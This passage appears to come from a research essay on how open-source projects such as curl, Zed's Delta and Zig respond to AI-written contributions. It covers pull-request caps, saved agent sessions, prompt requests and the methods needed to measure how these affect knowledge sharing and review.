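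The curl project had been handling vulnerability reports in private, and by October about ten were arriving each day. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, announced that reports of low or medium severity would become public GitHub issues from October 26. Over 90% of recent submissions had been below high severity. Publishing a report gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaw, but it also lets outsiders help assess the report and check the fix, and Stenberg hoped that people would learn from the discussions.

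The same week, the project limited each contributor to two open pull requests. In the October 24, 2026 issue of his email newsletter, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg complained that some people pasted long AI-written explanations instead of talking to the maintainers, probably because they did not understand their own changes.

Newcomers still contributed to curl. By November 21, the project had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year, and five of the 14 authors with at least ten commits were newcomers. Stenberg was spending more time than usual reviewing and commenting on newcomers' work, and thought the public vulnerability reports gave them more places to start. On December 5, Stenberg added that many were using AI for "the help and confidence they need".

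A project can therefore have a tight cap and still attract a record number of new contributors, although one project cannot show whether more would have come without the cap. Public issues also need careful counting. In November, Stenberg imported 45 findings from an Anthropic scanning program into the repository, partly with scripts. A study that treats every new issue as knowledge sharing would credit all of these findings to one developer.

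### What practitioners propose instead

Treude and Baltes looked for alternatives to pull requests in 50 documents that 31 organizations or individuals published between October 2025 and October 2026. They started from a news article about one alternative, followed links until two documents in a row added nothing new, and then ran web searches. Twenty-two of the documents came from vendors and nine from maintainers.

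Two language models independently coded the problems and solutions in each document, and the evidence for them. They agreed on 88% of 819 codes, and Treude settled the disagreements after reading the documents. Agreement was weakest on whether a document belonged in the review (kappa = 0.46). Two models can also make the same mistake, and no second person coded the documents.

The most common problem, raised in 35 documents, was that reviewers could not keep up. Lost provenance, meaning that nobody keeps the prompts and decisions behind AI-written code, appeared in 22. Unsettled norms for contributors and unclear accountability each appeared in 21, and volume and infrastructure in 15. The emphasis varied with what the writers sold. Lost provenance appeared in every document from the two companies whose products store agent sessions. Norms appeared in all nine documents from maintainers, and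 volume in none of them.

| Mechanism | What changes | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Review prioritized by risk | Reviewers concentrate on the riskiest parts of a change | 14 |
| Restriction | Fewer people may submit changes | 13 |
| Session checkpoint | A tool saves the agent's session alongside the code | 9 |
| Thread | Developers write and review code in a conversation with an agent | 8 |
| Prompt request | People review the instructions to the agent | 6 |
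| Agent identity and scope | Projects can tell agents apart and limit what they do | At least 5 |

The documents reported restriction as adopted more often than any other response, with seven project policies in force. This partly reflects the kinds of documents in the sample, since maintainers usually publish a policy to apply it, whereas vendors publish essays to interest people in a product. Treude and Baltes caution that their counts describe the documents and not the industry.

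No alternative has been shown to fill all five roles of a pull request, and outside contribution is the hardest role to replace. Only two documents described how strangers might contribute without pull requests, both by submitting prompts. Alejandro Revilla, founder of the payment software project jPOS, suggested that maintainers refine a contributor's prompt and generate the code themselves. Pedro Piñera suggested that a project's supporters pay to run the prompts. Neither reported that any project was doing this.

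A prompt request might still preserve some teaching, because the contributor would have to say what the software should do and why, and the maintainer could correct misunderstandings before any code existed. However, the contributor would learn little about how the code works.

### Review inside agent conversations

Delta, a tool from the code editor company Zed, lets developers review code without pull requests. A developer works with an agent in a thread. A reviewer opens a subthread with a separate working copy of the code, asks the agent to explain or revise something, and leaves comments that stay attached to the code as it changes. By September 16, 2026, 33 people had committed 570 changes to Delta's own repository this way. Zed still accepts pull requests for its editor, and its founder said "we're not going to strand contributors to prove a point". Treude and Baltes found no other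 organization that reported using a replacement for pull requests in practice.

Entire, a tool from a company of the same name, keeps the usual Git workflow. For each commit an AI agent produces, it uses a separate branch of the repository to store the prompts, the full transcript, the agent's tool calls and a list of the files involved.

Who can read these records depends on where they are stored. If a project publishes Entire's branch in a public repository, anyone can read it, though few people would think to look there. Zed hosts Delta's threads on its own service, so other people can read them only if Zed and the project allow it.

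A saved session could hold more of the reasoning behind a change than a comment thread does. If the user with the spreadsheet crash tells an agent, "My archives mix old and new dates, so don't stop the import," the session records that reason immediately. In the pull request, it came out only because a reviewer asked. The session would also show which other solutions the agent tried and why they failed, which people rarely write down.

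But the user and the agent may never raise the project's rule about logging a warning, because neither of them knows it. Human review is useful partly because it brings together people who know different things, which a saved conversation between one developer and an agent does not do. Delta's subthreads could do so if the reviewers write to each other as well as to the agent.

Session records can also be too long to use easily, since a reader looking for one reason may have to search through hours of failed attempts. Treude and Baltes plan an experiment in which developers review changes with the code alone, with the original prompt, with a short summary of the reasons, or with the full session. They will measure defects found, correct decisions and time spent. A study of knowledge sharing would also have to test whether a stranger can find and understand the reason for a change months later.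 So far, none of the 22 documents that describe lost provenance as a problem includes a test of whether session records help reviewers find defects.

### Reviews and projects missing from the data

A change that someone reviews carefully in Delta has no pull-request comments, so most existing studies would miss it or count it as unreviewed. This makes recent figures on declining review hard to interpret. Treude and Baltes give the example of Faros AI, which compared periods of low and high AI use among 22,000 developers and reported a 31.3% increase in pull requests merged without review. Faros sells tools for analyzing developers' work, so it benefits when managers worry about such trends.

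If 20% of pull requests used to go unreviewed, a 31.3% increase would raise the share to 26.3%. Reviewers could produce the same rise by moving 8% of their reviews into private conversations, without reviewing any less. If the 31.3% refers to a count rather than a share, the increase could also come from developers opening more pull requests. It is therefore weak evidence that people have stopped checking code, but later readers can't see any reviews that did move into private conversations.

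Projects that turn off pull requests cause a different error because they disappear from samples of new pull requests. Suppose 80 projects average three human comments per pull request, and 20 overloaded projects average one. The average across projects is 2.6. If all the overloaded projects turn off pull requests, the average rises to 3.0, an apparent improvement of about 15%, even though no reviewer is commenting more. If the projects with the most thorough reviews turned off pull requests instead, feedback would appear to decline.

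Caps and collaborator-only settings cause a subtler version of this problem. The project stays in the sample, but more of its pull requests come from insiders, who probably need fewer explanations. Explanations per pull request could then fall simply because the newcomers have gone.

Hidden pull requests also make past discussions harder to study. GH Archive may have recorded the old comments, but its coverage has been thin since late 2025, the period in which most of these restrictions began.

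### For and against restriction

The strongest argument for restriction is that it saves reviewers' limited attention for contributors who will learn from an explanation instead of pasting it into an agent. Restriction may also make reviewers more willing to explain. A developer of AutoGPT, an agent project, told GitHub that the cap had "helped us want to review pull requests again", although GitHub chose favorable quotes for its own feature.

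The project behind Zig, a programming language, bans AI-written contributions. In *Pledging Another $400,000 to the Zig Software Foundation* (2026), Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty and its vouching tool, says the philosophy behind the ban and the project's other community practices attracts and develops some of the most talented people in open source. This is an informed opinion from a major donor, but it doesn't show how many talented people the ban turned away.

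The case against closing contribution channels is that a project cannot know in advance who will learn. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which casual contributors were 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote only 1.7% of the commits. A project that shuts them out would lose very little code, but about half the people who receive feedback on an accepted change would no longer get any. Most of them would never have become regular contributors, but many regular contributors probably began this way. In another study they cite, about 30% of surveyed people whose pull requests had failed said the experience discouraged them.

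How far these arguments apply depends on the rule. A cap of two open pull requests doesn't affect a first-time contributor, who has only one. Vouching requires a newcomer to write a few sentences and wait, but it lets a maintainer correct a bad idea early. Closing the channel stops every newcomer, including those who wrote the code themselves. For knowledge sharing, caps and requests for an explanation therefore look clearly better than closure, although Ladybird's security concerns could still justify closing.

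### What an event study would need

An event study is a month-by-month version of difference-in-differences. Treude and Baltes plan one that compares projects that restricted or disabled pull requests with similar projects that did not. A suitable model would be

log(expected comments in project *i* in month *t*) = *a*ᵢ + *g*ₜ + Σₖ *β*ₖ × *R*ᵢₜₖ

As before, *a*ᵢ and *g*ₜ account for the project and the month. *R*ᵢₜₖ is 1 if month *t* is *k* months after project *i* introduced its restriction and 0 otherwise, and *k* is negative for months before the restriction. Each *β*ₖ measures how far restricted projects differed from the others *k* months after the restriction, relative to a chosen baseline month.

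A baseline from six months before the restriction would be safer than one from the month just before it. Projects restrict contributions when they are overwhelmed, so comments would probably fall from that month's peak even without a new rule. Data from the months in between would show when the project became overwhelmed.

Researchers would also need to know when each restriction began. GitHub's API shows a project's current settings but not when they changed, so researchers would have to reconstruct the dates from announcements and the edit histories of policy files. They should analyze caps, vouching and complete closure separately, and include issues and GitHub Discussions to see whether explanations moved there.

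Tracking individual contributors would be as important as tracking projects. If one project turns a newcomer away, they may contribute to another, and open source as a whole then loses less than the first project's data suggest. But if the second project is in the comparison group, the newcomer's contributions raise that group's activity and make the restriction look more harmful than it was.

The study would also have to be large. Zhong and colleagues' data show about five knowledge-transfer comments per project per year, not counting replies. At that rate, fifty restricted projects would produce only about 250 a year, barely enough to detect a 20% fall.

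According to Rahman and colleagues' summary of work by Chen and colleagues, projects that adopted explicit AI policies had more disclosure of AI use and richer interaction in review. This is encouraging for rules that set conditions, but projects that write careful policies may also be the ones that review carefully. The result is also about AI policies, which are not the same as closed channels.
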